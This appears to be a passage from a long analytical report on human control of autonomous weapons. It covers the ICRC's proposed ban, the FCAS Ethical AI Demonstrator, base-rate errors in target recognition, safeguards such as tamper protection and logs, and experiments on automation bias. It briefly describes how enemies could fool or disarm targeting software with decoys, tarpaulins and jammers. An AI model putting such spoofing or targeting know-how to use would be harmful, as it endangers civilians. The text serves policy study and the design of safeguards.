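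The supporters could also negotiate a treaty outside the convention. In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution calling for negotiations in the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, according to a Red Cross statement reported by Anews. A treaty made through the General Assembly would not need Russia's consent, but it would not bind Russia either, which is again Singapore's objection. Still, a widely accepted ban can sometimes make a weapon disreputable among states that never signed it.

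### The position of the Red Cross

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants a binding treaty whose main rules would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes banning any system that can be triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents a person.

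Enemy soldiers would benefit as much as civilians. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not pose a significant risk to civilians and to people who are wounded, sick or surrendering. It also sees a risk that police forces, armed groups or criminals would use them.

It would allow autonomous attacks on objects only if they are military *by nature*, such as tanks, missiles, warships and military radars, because these remain military while other objects can stop being lawful targets. A bus that carries troops in the morning may carry schoolchildren in the afternoon, and a weapon set to attack it may not detect the change.

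The rule is easier to apply than "appropriate" judgement, because a lawyer can compare it with the target list in the software. In the valley, it would forbid a munition that looks for men in uniform or for the barn where they keep their missiles, but not one that looks for launchers. The two men asleep beside the launcher could still die in an attack that the launcher triggered and no person had approved. The ICRC would also restrict weapons that target vehicles, through requirements on human control and predictability. Even so, its position protects soldiers in the open much better than soldiers next to their equipment.

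### The soldier who decides

Nearly all these texts protect the people under attack. Their provisions on the soldiers who carry out attacks mainly impose duties. Article 57 sets out what those who plan or decide on an attack must do, and international criminal law does not excuse a soldier who obeys a manifestly unlawful order. Both rules depend on someone being able to recognise a mistake or a crime. Neither gives the analyst a right to the time or information she would need to do so, and none of the texts protects the freedom to hold fire when an attack would be lawful.

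The September elements rightly keep responsibility with human beings, but the experts removed the references to traceability and explainability. This could leave a lieutenant worse off, because she might have to answer for an attack that she could not have understood at the time and that no inquiry could reconstruct afterwards. Supporters of those references mostly defended them as protection for victims, but they would also have protected the lieutenant.

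US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 does more for operators than any of the international texts. It requires room for judgement and obliges designers to make the controls readily understandable to trained operators, show them the state of the system, and give them clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. These duties fall on the department and its contractors. An operator whose system doesn't meet these requirements can complain, but the directive gives her no right to refuse the work.

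German law gives soldiers a right to refuse some orders, though nobody wrote it with drones in mind. Under section 11 of the Soldiers Act, a soldier who does not carry out an order that violates human dignity is not guilty of disobedience, and she may not obey an order that would make her commit a crime. Soldiers can also appeal to the freedom of conscience in the constitution. In 2005 the Federal Administrative Court cleared a Bundeswehr major who had refused to continue working on a software project because he feared it would support the war in Iraq. His case concerned the software's purpose, whereas an analyst ordered to approve targets faster than she can look at them would have to argue that the pace itself violates somebody's dignity, perhaps her own.

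## Engineering designs meant to keep the soldier in charge

The analyst is legally responsible for mistakes she may not have had the time or information to notice. Engineers can give her some of that time and information, because they decide what her screen shows, how she can question it and what happens if she does nothing. The Future Combat Air System (FCAS), the European programme of crewed jets and uncrewed "remote carriers", is a useful case because German engineers began working on these questions long before there was an aircraft.

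### What is left of FCAS

France and Germany launched FCAS in 2017 to replace the Rafale and the Eurofighter, and Spain joined later. The French company Dassault was to lead work on the fighter, and Airbus was to lead work on the remote carriers and the *combat cloud*, the network connecting aircraft, drones and other systems. The companies never settled who would control the fighter's design. UA.News' *Pistorius links FCAS collapse to disputes among industrial partners* reports that the governments also wanted different aircraft, because France needed one that could fly from an aircraft carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, and Germany did not.

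In June 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz and President Emmanuel Macron gave up the joint fighter. France now plans a national aircraft for 2040, while Germany has not chosen a replacement. *Germany’s Pistorius Wants Fighter Jet Partnership Decision by March* (dpa, 2026) reports that the defence minister expects a decision by the end of March 2027 on whether to join the British, Italian and Japanese fighter programme or back a European project led by Airbus.

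The combat cloud has survived, at least as an intention. A German official described it as the real core of FCAS in Daily Sabah's *France, Germany scrap joint fighter jet project amid industry dispute*. The head of the French air force told parliament in October that work on it with Germany must "absolutely continue", according to Defense News' *France to go it alone on next-gen combat aircraft after FCAS collapse* (2026). Funding is less certain, because the existing FCAS contracts end in 2026. *German, Spanish FCAS companies rally to preserve breakthrough fighter tech* (Sprenger, 2026) describes companies asking the government to keep paying for the work.

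Losing the fighter also affects human control. In a 2024 interview with Ethics and Armed Forces, *If you do without superior technologies, you forgo the ability to act*, the retired air force general Ansgar Rieks conceded that an enemy may cut the data link to a drone. He said the pilot of the crewed jet would then be the human in the loop and make the final decision. Until Germany has plans for a new jet, nobody can say where that person will sit. But the software ideas do not depend on a particular aircraft, so a later programme could adopt them.

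### Four kinds of assistance

Wolfgang Koch of Fraunhofer FKIE starts from the principle that only persons can perceive and act responsibly. He distinguishes four kinds of assistance that machines could give them.

*Cognitive* assistance combines data from sensors, observers and background sources into one picture. In the valley, it would link the object under the trees to the radar signal from the night before. *Volitive* assistance, from the Latin word for willing, turns a person's overall decision into a long series of commands. If the commander wants to see the vehicle from the north, software plans the route, turns the camera and manages the radio link. The same kind of software can direct weapons, so one decision may trigger many actions.

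Cognitive and volitive assistance let people see and do more, but people with a false picture of the situation are dangerous when they have a fast weapon. Koch therefore adds two checks. *Reflective* assistance prompts users to ask whether their picture is true, which he defines as matching the actual situation. *Normative* assistance helps them check whether a choice is good, which he defines as matching the applicable norms. For simplicity, he takes these to be the rules of engagement.

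Reflective assistance can look for many kinds of error. A sensor may be faulty, or an enemy may have taken it over. An algorithm may report an object that does not exist or miss one that does. Koch also lists "data incest", in which the same information returns by several routes and looks like independent confirmation. Suppose the analyst labels an object a probable launcher, and a neighbouring unit copies the label onto its own map. An hour later that map reaches her as a second source, although it only repeats her own guess. Software that tracks where each piece of data came from could warn her.

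Warning the soldier about a blind spot is harder because the software has no data there to check. Reflective assistance works best when it can compare sources that fail for different reasons. If everything on the screen comes from one camera and one recognition program, it has little to compare.

Normative assistance is more limited than its name suggests. A program that compares a soldier's choice with the rules of engagement can't help her much when those rules are missing or contradict each other.

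The scheme does not guarantee that a person approves every attack. An army could adopt all four kinds of assistance and still have its soldiers only supervise the weapons, or give them no part in the decision to attack. Koch wants commanders to have superior information and freedom of action, and he speaks of "meaningful authorization". But he also thinks fully automated weapons on uncrewed aircraft may be justifiable, even necessary, in some situations, provided that a distinct "somebody" is always responsible.

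Koch does not expect soldiers to understand the software completely, either. In a chapter of *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, he and Florian Keisinger of Airbus argue that explanations can at best turn a "black box" into a grey one, and that even systems people can explain in principle become too complex in practice. Koch compares the user to a hunter, who does not know what goes on inside his dog but knows how to work with it. The comparison is a good argument for long training with one system. But a hunter usually sees the deer himself before he shoots, while a soldier may have to rely on the drone's sensors, and an update can change the software's behavior overnight without any visible sign.

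### The Ethical AI Demonstrator

To let soldiers try such assistance, Airbus commissioned Fraunhofer FKIE and a Munich software company to build the Ethical AI Demonstrator, a simulator for finding and identifying targets. An expert group on responsible technology, which Airbus and FKIE had set up in 2019, decided on the project in April 2021.

*„Ethics-by-design“ für FCAS* (Koch and Grohs, 2023) describes a scenario in which an air force wants to destroy an enemy power relay station, but the enemy has concentrated SA-22 batteries nearby. The SA-22 is a truck-mounted Russian air-defence system with twelve missiles and two double-barrelled guns. It is difficult to identify from the air because its crew can cover the weapons with a tarpaulin, its camouflage varies, and many civilian trucks and some of the air force's own trucks look similar. One version of the SA-22 is mounted on a German-made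 vehicle.

Koch's 2022 plan takes the user through these steps:

1. A remote carrier flies ahead of the main force. The user operates its sensors and looks for enemy vehicles, sometimes with the help of AI and sometimes without, so that one can compare the results.
2. The recognition software highlights objects on the video and adds the type of vehicle and a level of certainty.
3. The user has to identify all the relevant objects. For any of them she can open a confirmation dialogue.
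4. The dialogue offers a magnified image and highlights the parts of the vehicle that the software recognised.
5. It shows what each sensor contributed, which one "tipped the scales" towards a hostile classification, and how confident the system is in each kind of sensor.
6. It checks the rules of engagement as far as fixed algorithms can, and the user confirms the result.

The magnified image may be the simplest and most useful of these aids. It lets the analyst apply knowledge that the software lacks, for example that a folded drill has a thread along its length. The sensor display would show her whether a camera and a radio receiver agree or whether the camera alone produced the label. She could then decide to send another sensor instead of studying the same picture for longer.

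Koch calls the dialogues optional. If each takes a minute, checking 68 highlighted objects would take more than an hour, so a busy soldier will probably open the dialogue only for the objects she already doubts, leaving convincing mistakes unchecked.

*FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a simpler version than the one planned. It runs in a web browser and plays a video from Airbus's pilot training simulator, in which military vehicles stand among civilian buildings. A recognition program marks the objects it classifies as air-defence systems. The user can confirm a mark, reject it or set it aside for further investigation, using three buttons below the video. Osswald and colleagues mention neither a breakdown by sensor nor a check of the rules of engagement.

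Next to the video, the user sees a heatmap of the vehicle. The designers had to treat Airbus's recognition program as a black box, so they made the heatmap with LIME, a method that needs no access to the program's inner workings. LIME runs the program on many altered copies of an image and records how the answer changes. It then fits a simple model to those answers and colours the parts of the image that mattered most. If the colour lies on the missile tubes, the program has at least used a relevant part of the image, but if it lies on the trees, the analyst can see that the program recognises launchers by their surroundings, as the wolf-and-husky program recognised wolves by the snow.

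A heatmap shows which part of an image the system relied on, but not whether that part is good evidence. A drilling mast can occupy the same place on a truck as a set of missile tubes. If the system mistook the mast for tubes, the heatmap would highlight the mast, which might make the mistake more persuasive. It takes experiments to find out whether explanations make people less likely to follow bad advice.

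The button for further investigation is a good idea because it lets the analyst express doubt without claiming that the software is wrong. But all three buttons respond to something the software has already marked, so they do not help when it misses a battery under a tarpaulin. Koch had wanted the project to examine letting users designate targets by hand as well, and he noted that leaving designation to AI alone might seem unethical.

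No published results of a user trial have been found. The demonstrator records what its users do, but Osswald and colleagues report no findings from those records. Koch and Grohs list a discussion of version 1.0 in October 2022 and another of version 2.0 in March 2023, with politicians present. These meetings may have improved the design, but they can't show whether soldiers catch more mistakes with it.

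Rieks mentions a test of another system, which proposed plans for air operations. The German air force trained it with exercises and simulations, and the operators said they would always have made the same choice. He found this troubling, since a system that only proposes what people would have chosen anyway is of little use. But seeing a reasonable proposal first may have led the operators to sincerely believe they would have thought of it themselves. To rule that out, the air force would have had to ask them for their own plans before showing them the system's.

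Uncrewed aircraft can give people more time to judge a target, provided that commanders are willing to lose some of the aircraft. According to Koch and Grohs, an SA-22 needs only four to six seconds from acquiring a target to launching a missile. Nobody can work through a confirmation dialogue in that time. But in the scenario, the missile would be aimed at a remote carrier with nobody on board, so the air force can accept the risk of losing the drone and let the analyst finish looking. The pilot of a crewed aircraft in the same place would have a strong reason to shoot first.

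### Why most marks can be wrong

How reliable a highlighted object is, even when it comes with a certainty level, depends on the proportion of real targets among the vehicles the drone sees. Suppose 1,000 vehicles pass under the camera in a day, 20 of them are lawful targets, and the recogniser correctly identifies 95 per cent of targets and 95 per cent of other vehicles.

| | Marked as target | Not marked | Total |
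|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| Other vehicles | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 68 | 932 | 1,000 |

The recogniser finds 19 of the 20 targets. It also marks 5 per cent of the 980 other vehicles, which is 49. Of the 68 marks, only 19 are right:

19 / (19 + 49) ≈ 0.28

So only about 28 per cent of the marks are correct, even though the recogniser is right 95 per cent of the time. Wrong marks outnumber correct ones because there are far more vehicles it could mark wrongly than vehicles it could mark correctly.

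A manufacturer could miss this problem without being dishonest. On a test range where half of the 1,000 vehicles are targets, the same recogniser marks 475 correctly and 25 wrongly, so 95 per cent of its marks are right. The program is the same in the valley, but the mix of traffic is different. An analyst who sees "95%" beside a mark needs to know whether it means the share of targets that the recogniser marks or the share of its marks that are right.

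Better recognition helps, but the improvement has to be large. For nine in ten of its marks in the valley to be right, the software could wrongly mark only about two of the 980 other vehicles, so it would have to be right about them 99.8 per cent of the time. Adding a second sensor is often more practical. If it is also right 95 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently, marking only the vehicles that both sensors identify as launchers leaves about 18 correct marks and two or three wrong ones. About 88 per cent of the marks are then right, but two launchers are missed instead of one.

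That calculation fails if the same thing fools both sensors. Two cameras pointed at the same tarpaulin are hardly independent, but a camera and a radio receiver may be. The heatmap adds no independent evidence because it comes from the same image and the same recogniser.

The analyst can act as the second sensor. If she accepts all 19 correct marks and rejects nine out of ten of the wrong ones, about five mistakes remain instead of 49, and roughly four in five of the remaining marks are correct. This is a large gain for the people in the other 44 vehicles, but it requires her to overrule the software in about 44 of 68 cases. An army that makes her justify each rejection as a departure from expert advice would penalise her for doing her job well.

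### Rules that can become software

Some rules of engagement are easy to translate into code. Koch, drawing on the lawyer Tassilo Singer, thinks a large part of them could become algorithms at the level where soldiers carry out a mission. The clearest case is a no-strike zone. The staff enter the coordinates of a village clinic and a distance, say 300 metres, and the software blocks any attack inside that circle without needing to recognise the clinic. But the rule protects only places that somebody has entered. If the doctor moves her patients to the school overnight, the zone will stay around the empty clinic until someone changes it.

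The duty of distinction is harder to program, because the software has to estimate what an object is. Koch suggests a confidence threshold below which the system cannot attack automatically. Military reporting already ties words to percentages in a similar way. In the scale he cites, "possibly" means less than 30 per cent, "likely" 30 to 90 per cent, and "probable" more than 90. By that scale, a box on the screen that is right 28 per cent of the time only "possibly" marks a target, however definite it looks.

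A threshold is useful only if the scores are *calibrated*, meaning that they match how often the software is right. Among objects with a calibrated score of 98 per cent, 98 in 100 are targets. A commander who sets the threshold at 98 per cent therefore accepts about two errors in every 100 attacks on objects that just reach it, and fewer on objects with higher scores.

Koch warns that such a number might imply that attacking two civilians in 100 attacks is acceptable. A commander also cannot tell from the error rate how many people would die, since a wrongly identified truck may be empty or carry a family of five.

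Human analysts make such errors too, but usually nobody has set an acceptable rate beforehand. A stated threshold at least shows what the commander has accepted, but it becomes harmful when she bases the whole decision on it. A score of 98 per cent for "launcher" does not indicate whether the crew are trying to surrender or a woman is leading goats past the vehicle. Software calibrated on a test range full of launchers will also give scores that are too high in a valley full of lorries, so somebody has to check the calibration where the drone will fly.

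Proportionality is hard to translate into software for a different reason. Civilian harm and military advantage have no common unit, so software cannot weigh them against each other. It can estimate how many people a warhead would probably kill, which is valuable when done quickly, and it could calculate the likely consequences of several courses of action. Koch says that some legal principles of this kind cannot be put into algorithmic form, and he sees no technical solution in sight for decisions about values.

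Suppose a ministry programs a drone to allow two expected civilian deaths for each launcher it destroys. At 6:30 the launcher threatens four helicopters on their way to collect wounded soldiers. At 6:50 the pilots find another route, and destroying the launcher matters much less. The camera still shows the launcher's truck beside the same houses, and the program still permits two deaths. Somebody has to know why the commander wanted the attack to notice that most of the reason for it is gone.

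The software could still use a number as a ceiling, blocking any attack with more than two expected civilian deaths, but an estimate of one would not give anyone permission to attack. The other rules should work the same way. The program may stop an attack by itself, but passing its checks should never be enough to start one. The display could also list what the software has not checked. Otherwise, an analyst who sees green ticks for location, type of target and time of day may assume that someone has assessed proportionality too.

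Koch is less cautious about the long run. He suggests starting with assistants that handle the simple rules and leave the complex ones to people, and he expects the system to take over more as operators come to trust it. In the 2024 interview, he said that algorithms could already be used to determine what complies with the law and the rules of engagement. That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement about proportionality. Trust is also a poor reason to hand over more of the rules, because an operator may come to trust the software after it has proved itself or after she has stopped checking it.

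### Further safeguards

Threats to human control arise both before the analyst sees anything and after she has decided. Engineers and commanders have several ways to deal with these threats, but none does so completely.

**Limits on area, time and type of target** keep a weapon out of situations its commander never considered. Koch gives the example of a frigate whose defences engage incoming missiles automatically. He says the captain switches them on deliberately and would not do so while arriving for Kiel Week, a sailing festival. *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems* includes among such controls a ban on using a system in cities and even a fence around a machine's workplace. But a boundary on a map restricts only the drone, so refugees can still walk into an area that was empty at dawn. A limit on the type of target also depends on the recognition software, since a drone allowed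 to attack only launchers will attack a drilling truck if the software labels it a launcher.

Calibrated uncertainty protects the user from false confidence and could also protect her from unfair blame. Rieks describes a dilemma in which an officer is blamed for following bad advice, because someone with her experience should have known better, or for rejecting good advice, because she ignored an excellent system. He wants the machine to display its level of certainty so that she can cite it to justify either decision. But that level can be wrong in unfamiliar cases. A program can give a high score to a kind of truck that was never in its training images, and an enemy has a strong incentive to create such cases. Engineers can add a warning for objects unlike anything in the training data, but it will miss some of them too.

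**Aborting an attack** when the link fails or the scene changes is meant to keep a drone from acting on a decision that has gone out of date while it is in the air. FCAS Forum's *AG Technical Responsibility Meeting Protocol* records that the expert group raised the question of failed communications in one of its meetings. The safest rule for the people on the ground is that a drone breaks off when it loses its link. But the enemy can then protect every launcher with a jammer, so the army will be tempted to change the rule as soon as the jamming starts. Software that checks for changes in the scene may also miss those it wasn't trained to recognize. It can detect a bus that has stopped beside the launcher if it was trained to recognize buses, but it may not detect a white shirt tied to a stick as a sign of surrender.

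Rieks also insists that people must always be able to override the machine. He cites the pilot who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, a choice he thinks a machine would almost certainly have rejected. But he also cites the 2002 collision over Überlingen, which the aircraft's warning systems would have prevented if a controller under great pressure had not intervened. A soldier who overrides a weapon to stop an attack risks losing an opportunity, but one who overrides it to attack inside a no-strike zone removes the protection of everyone there. Any member of the crew should therefore be able to stop an attack with one action, while forcing one past a block should require a second person and leave a record.

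Koch proposes **tamper protection** that blocks all automated use of weapons as soon as the system detects interference with its controls, and that only special keys can unlock. This could stop an intruder, or a frustrated crew who want to lower the threshold without permission. It would not stop a commander who holds the key and has the authority to lower the threshold, but does so foolishly. An enemy can also deceive the drone without touching its software, by using a wooden launcher or a tarpaulin. An enemy who finds out what triggers the block can set it off deliberately to disarm the drones.

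Logs are meant to let investigators establish afterwards who decided what. A useful log would record the image the analyst saw, the score, the threshold in force and who had set it, the software version, how long she had to decide and which button she pressed. An inquiry into the drillers' deaths could then tell whether she was careless or had only nine seconds and a blurred picture. But a log can't show what she understood. It might record that a dialogue was open for 40 seconds, when she spent that time reading a message from her sergeant. Superiors could also use logs to identify and pressure analysts who they think reject too many targets. Soldiers would have more reason to trust the logs if an office outside their chain of command kept a copy.

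**Testing by outsiders** guards against bias from the manufacturer's and the army's interest in a good result. Koch calls for simulation, real-life tests and audits by third parties, possibly certification authorities, in addition to the legal review of new weapons under Article 36. Rieks points to civil aviation, where engineers prove that critical parts almost never fail and insurance covers the rest. To be 95 per cent confident that a recogniser makes fewer than one error in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 representative cases in a row without a mistake. The comparison with aviation is imperfect because an enemy, unlike the weather, adapts deliberately, and one who learns that the software looks for missile tubes will cover them.

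### Whether assistance secures judgement

A sceptic can accept all these safeguards and still suspect that they will mainly make the weapon respectable. The FCAS engineers have given that suspicion some support. Fraunhofer FKIE calls the expert group independent, although the institute and Airbus created it and two German ministries are among its members. Airbus, which had a large share of the programme, also commissioned the demonstrator. Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence* gives the goal as laying the foundations for certification and "ethical approval of FCAS". In 2021 Airbus had already assessed eight uses of AI in the programme against a European Union checklist for trustworthy AI, according to FCAS Forum's *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS* (2021).

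The people involved openly acknowledge the political benefit. Koch writes that without visible and verifiable analyses of controllability and accountability, such projects "would hardly be politically, societally, and financially enforceable." Rieks sees an advantage in the term "meaningful human control" because it steers the debate away from a ban. People can seek public consent in good faith, and a company that wants to sell an aircraft can still build effective safeguards for it. But a test should be able to end in failure, and neither Koch nor Osswald and colleagues state what result with the demonstrator would have led them to advise against using the software.

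The more serious objection is that a better display may not reduce workload. Rieks says the aim is to reduce abuse without restricting what the system can do, but the analyst with eight drones may most need a restriction that gives her fewer objects to check an hour. If a better display halves the time she needs for each check, her brigade can leave her with twice the time to think or give her 16 drones. Military buyers have an obvious reason to prefer the 16 drones. A good display can then leave her as hurried as before and make it harder for her to complain.

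Adaptive automation, a common technique listed in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, could even make this worse. It adjusts how much the machine does based on the situation and the operator's workload. This is sensible for sharing navigation or camera pointing. For approving attacks, it would shift decisions to software when there are the most to make and the analyst knows least about each. A design that protected her judgement would instead hold back new targets until she had caught up.

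*Meaningful human control and complex human machine assemblages* argues that designers can't assume a careful initial division of work between person and program will last, because both change with use. An analyst may click through a display in her tenth week that made her think in her first, so someone has to measure its effect again after months of service.

The demonstrator could supply some of the missing evidence, since it already records what users do. Its designers placed the launchers in the simulated video, so they know which vehicles are launchers. They could count how many wrong marks soldiers reject with and without the heatmap, when rested and when tired, and at 20 and 120 objects an hour.

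## Experiments on people who decide with automated advice

Psychologists, engineers and political scientists have run simpler versions of that test for more than twenty years, mostly with students and members of the public and more recently with military cadets. They have mainly studied *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking, even when it is wrong. In an error of commission, the analyst reports a drilling truck as a launcher because the software marked it as one. In an error of omission, she overlooks a launcher because the software did not mark it. *Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failing, rejecting advice that one had good reason to accept.

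These experiments bear on whether a person who formally approves an attack really decides it. An experimenter can change the machine's advice while keeping the evidence the same. If people's answers change with the advice, even when the evidence should have led them to a better answer, then the advice determines much of the outcome, although a person gives the final approval.

### Changing one's mind about a missile

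Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, put 135 people from a university through a simulated drone mission. The instructions reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 rounds, they saw eight grey images of places, each for about two-thirds of a second. Four were marked with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian and say how sure they were. A humanoid robot, either standing in the room or projected on a screen, gave its opinion. Participants could then change their answer before firing a missile or withdrawing.

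The robot's advice was worthless, because a program made it contradict the participant at random in half the rounds. Participants changed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time when the robot contradicted them, and they changed their decision about the missile just as readily. When it agreed with them, they kept their answer 98.8 per cent of the time. Their first answers were right in 72.1 per cent of rounds, but after a contradiction only 53.8 per cent of their final answers were right, little better than chance.

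In a second study, 423 people did the task online with one of three robots: the humanoid, a talking machine without a human shape, or a machine that answered in a text box. When the robot contradicted them, participants changed their answer 67.3 per cent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. They changed their answer in 65.1 per cent of these cases with the text box and 67.9 per cent with the humanoid. A plain label on a military screen may therefore be about as persuasive as a humanoid robot.

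Participants followed the robot's advice selectively. They were more likely to change a wrong first answer than a right one, and less willing to change an answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Those who changed their answers had been less confident at the start, at 49 out of 100 in the first study, compared with 66 for those who kept them. In the second study, participants also rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who is unsure and believes she has a good adviser has a reason to follow it, but participants were mistaken in believing the robot was a good adviser. They had no way to find this out because nobody told them whether their answers were right, though the robot's introduction did mention that it could be wrong.

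An analyst is often in a similar position, since she may learn what the munition hit only days later, if at all. But she can still see the vehicle on her screen while she decides, whereas these participants had to rely on their memory of a brief image. Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge that their task does not resemble real military target identification. The results therefore do not show that soldiers give way two-thirds of the time.

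### From nine countries to West Point

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave people evidence they could check. About 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or the enemy's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they played ten rounds in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify each partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds they then received a recommendation, supposedly from a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either thoroughly tested or still in testing, and made the advice right or wrong at random.

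Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds where they could. This figure is not directly comparable with the far higher one from the drone mission, because it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. The advice was random and each question had two answers, so the adviser contradicted participants about half the time. If hardly anyone changed an answer that the adviser had just confirmed, participants gave way in nearly half of the contradictions.

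People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer on an AI's advice. Their estimated chance of doing so was 25 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. The experiment compared different people and gave nobody a course, so it doesn't show whether a half-day course would move soldiers from the lowest group into the middle one, as an army might worry.

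The experiment is better evidence of what makes people rely on advice than of how much harm this reliance does. Half the advice was right, so changing an answer was often an improvement. The average participant got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, barely more than guessing would give, and people who can hardly do a task lose little by following advice. Participants who got every practice round right changed their answers less often, about 18 per cent of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right.

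Soldiers should be better at the task than that. In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave it to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were no older than 25 and had attended university. They looked mainly at the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to the aircraft's features.

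The cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent of all the easy rounds with an AI adviser, compared with 9.0 per cent for the public. Counting only the rounds where the AI's advice was wrong, and adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the estimates are 8.3 and 18.2 per cent. Even these figures include rounds in which the participant was already wrong and the advice could do no harm. In the practice rounds, the cadets got 77 per cent right and the public 52 per cent. If they did as well in the easy rounds before seeing the advice, then wrong advice, when given, changed very roughly one in nine of the cadets' right answers and one in three of the public's.

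This is the best evidence so far against the assumption that military personnel are especially likely to follow a machine's advice. The cadets also expressed more wariness about AI than the public did. More of them disagreed than agreed that it is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree.

It is much less certain that the cadets' education explains the gap between them and the public. Kahn and colleagues credit military and AI training but say they cannot prove it. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets three years later, after chatbots had become familiar. The public sample came from nine countries, while the cadets came from one academy, where fewer than half of those invited finished the survey, which earned them a little course credit. One of the three researchers works at West Point, and the results reflect well on its teaching. The overall rates of changing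 answers given in the paper's text are also about half those in its tables, with no explanation, so the gap between the groups is more trustworthy than either group's rate.

Cadets of about 22 have also not spent a year working with a program that is almost always right. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, warns that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained users such as pilots.

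### Trusting the machine too little

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 per cent of the easy rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and they conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. This conclusion is doubtful because they seem to have included rounds in which the cadet had already given the same answer as the AI. Each of the 236 cadets played five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions used an AI adviser, so there were about 524 easy rounds with AI advice, and Kahn and colleagues count 516. If matching answers were included, a cadet who answered correctly, received the same answer from the AI and kept her own would count as having rejected correct advice.

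Douer and Meyer provide better evidence that people trust automated advice too little, from a laboratory experiment testing their measure of a person's share in a decision. Sixty students in Tel Aviv played quality inspectors in a factory. Each item appeared as a rectangle. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so participants could not be certain from length alone. A red or green light showed a machine's verdict. Participants gained one point for a correct decision, lost one point for rejecting a good item and lost two points for accepting a defective one. They made 100 decisions with each of two machines and learned after each decision whether it was correct.

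Douer and Meyer set the overlap so that half the participants could be right about 69 per cent of the time on their own and the other half about 87 per cent. One machine matched the ability of the first group and the other matched the second. The predictions are for someone who uses the machine perfectly.

| Participant's own ability | Machine's ability | Predicted share of the decision | Measured share |
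|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | Lower | 69% | 77% |
| Lower | Higher | 12% | 46% |
| Higher | Lower | 87% | 85% |
| Higher | Higher | 47% | 60% |

People who had poor information and a good machine kept almost half the decision for themselves, although they should have left nearly all of it to the machine. Converted into percentages, their results come to about 84 per cent right, but they would have got 87 per cent right by copying the machine's light. In a second experiment, 30 students kept nearly the same share of the decision, 43 per cent.

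A person in the loop can therefore make the results worse, and defenders of human control should not promise otherwise. Their case is stronger for the analyst near the village than for the inspectors in the factory, because the analyst can notice goats, children and a white shirt on a stick, while the inspectors had only length to judge.

These students trusted a good machine too little, while Holbrook and colleagues' participants trusted a useless one too much. The students could look at the rectangle while they decided, and they found out each time whether they had been right. The people in the drone mission could do neither, which probably explains a good deal of the difference in trust, though the tasks also differed in other ways. The students still overrated themselves despite the feedback, but it let them see that machines make mistakes.

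The second experiment also tested a machine that was equally good at telling good items from defective ones but had a much lower threshold for showing red. It caught 99.6 per cent of defective items and wrongly flagged 65 per cent of the good ones, so only about half its red lights were correct. Participants thought it was a poor machine, and their share of the decision rose to 85 per cent. In the valley, a low score threshold might similarly leave more of the judgement to the analyst, but she would have many more marks to check.

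In the first experiment, the weaker participants rated their own responsibility at 4.3 out of 7 with the worse machine and 2.5 with the better one. These ratings depended more on how good they thought the machine was than on how much they had contributed. They also agreed less strongly that another person using the better machine "remains responsible". An army that keeps telling its analysts how excellent the software is could make them feel less responsible for an attack, even if their work stays the same.

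People have also died because operators trusted automation too little. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement instead. Horowitz and Kahn give a 2003 example of too much trust, in which faults in the Patriot missile system's automatic tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Established practice had favoured the automatic settings.

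### Advice about right and wrong

People seem more resistant to a machine's advice when it concerns morals. A 2025 field study, *Robots in the moral loop*, compared robot and human advisers on military dilemmas in which saving more lives conflicted with moral rules. Participants with a robot adviser often questioned whether it should advise them at all. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None mentioned following it blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as that fewer people would die.

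People wrote these explanations themselves, and few would admit to following a robot blindly. The advice may also have swayed some of them without their noticing.

Targeting software mostly avoids this resistance to moral advice because it seldom gives any. Instead, it labels an object as, for example, a probable launcher. An analyst who would never take a computer's advice on whom it is right to kill may still accept that label, which in the valley strongly influences who dies.

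### Remedies

In the nine-country experiment, describing the AI as thoroughly tested had a small effect on the general public, raising the rate of changed answers by less than two percentage points. The cadets responded more strongly, changing their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Among members of the public of the same age, the rates were nearly equal, at 11.7 and 11.4 per cent.

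Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of well-judged trust, and it was reasonable given what the cadets knew. But the "well-tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. The cadets had responded to a sentence describing the adviser, and a manufacturer could write the same sentence about a bad product. Neither experiment showed participants scores for individual objects, such as 60 per cent for one vehicle and 98 for the next, as an analyst would see.

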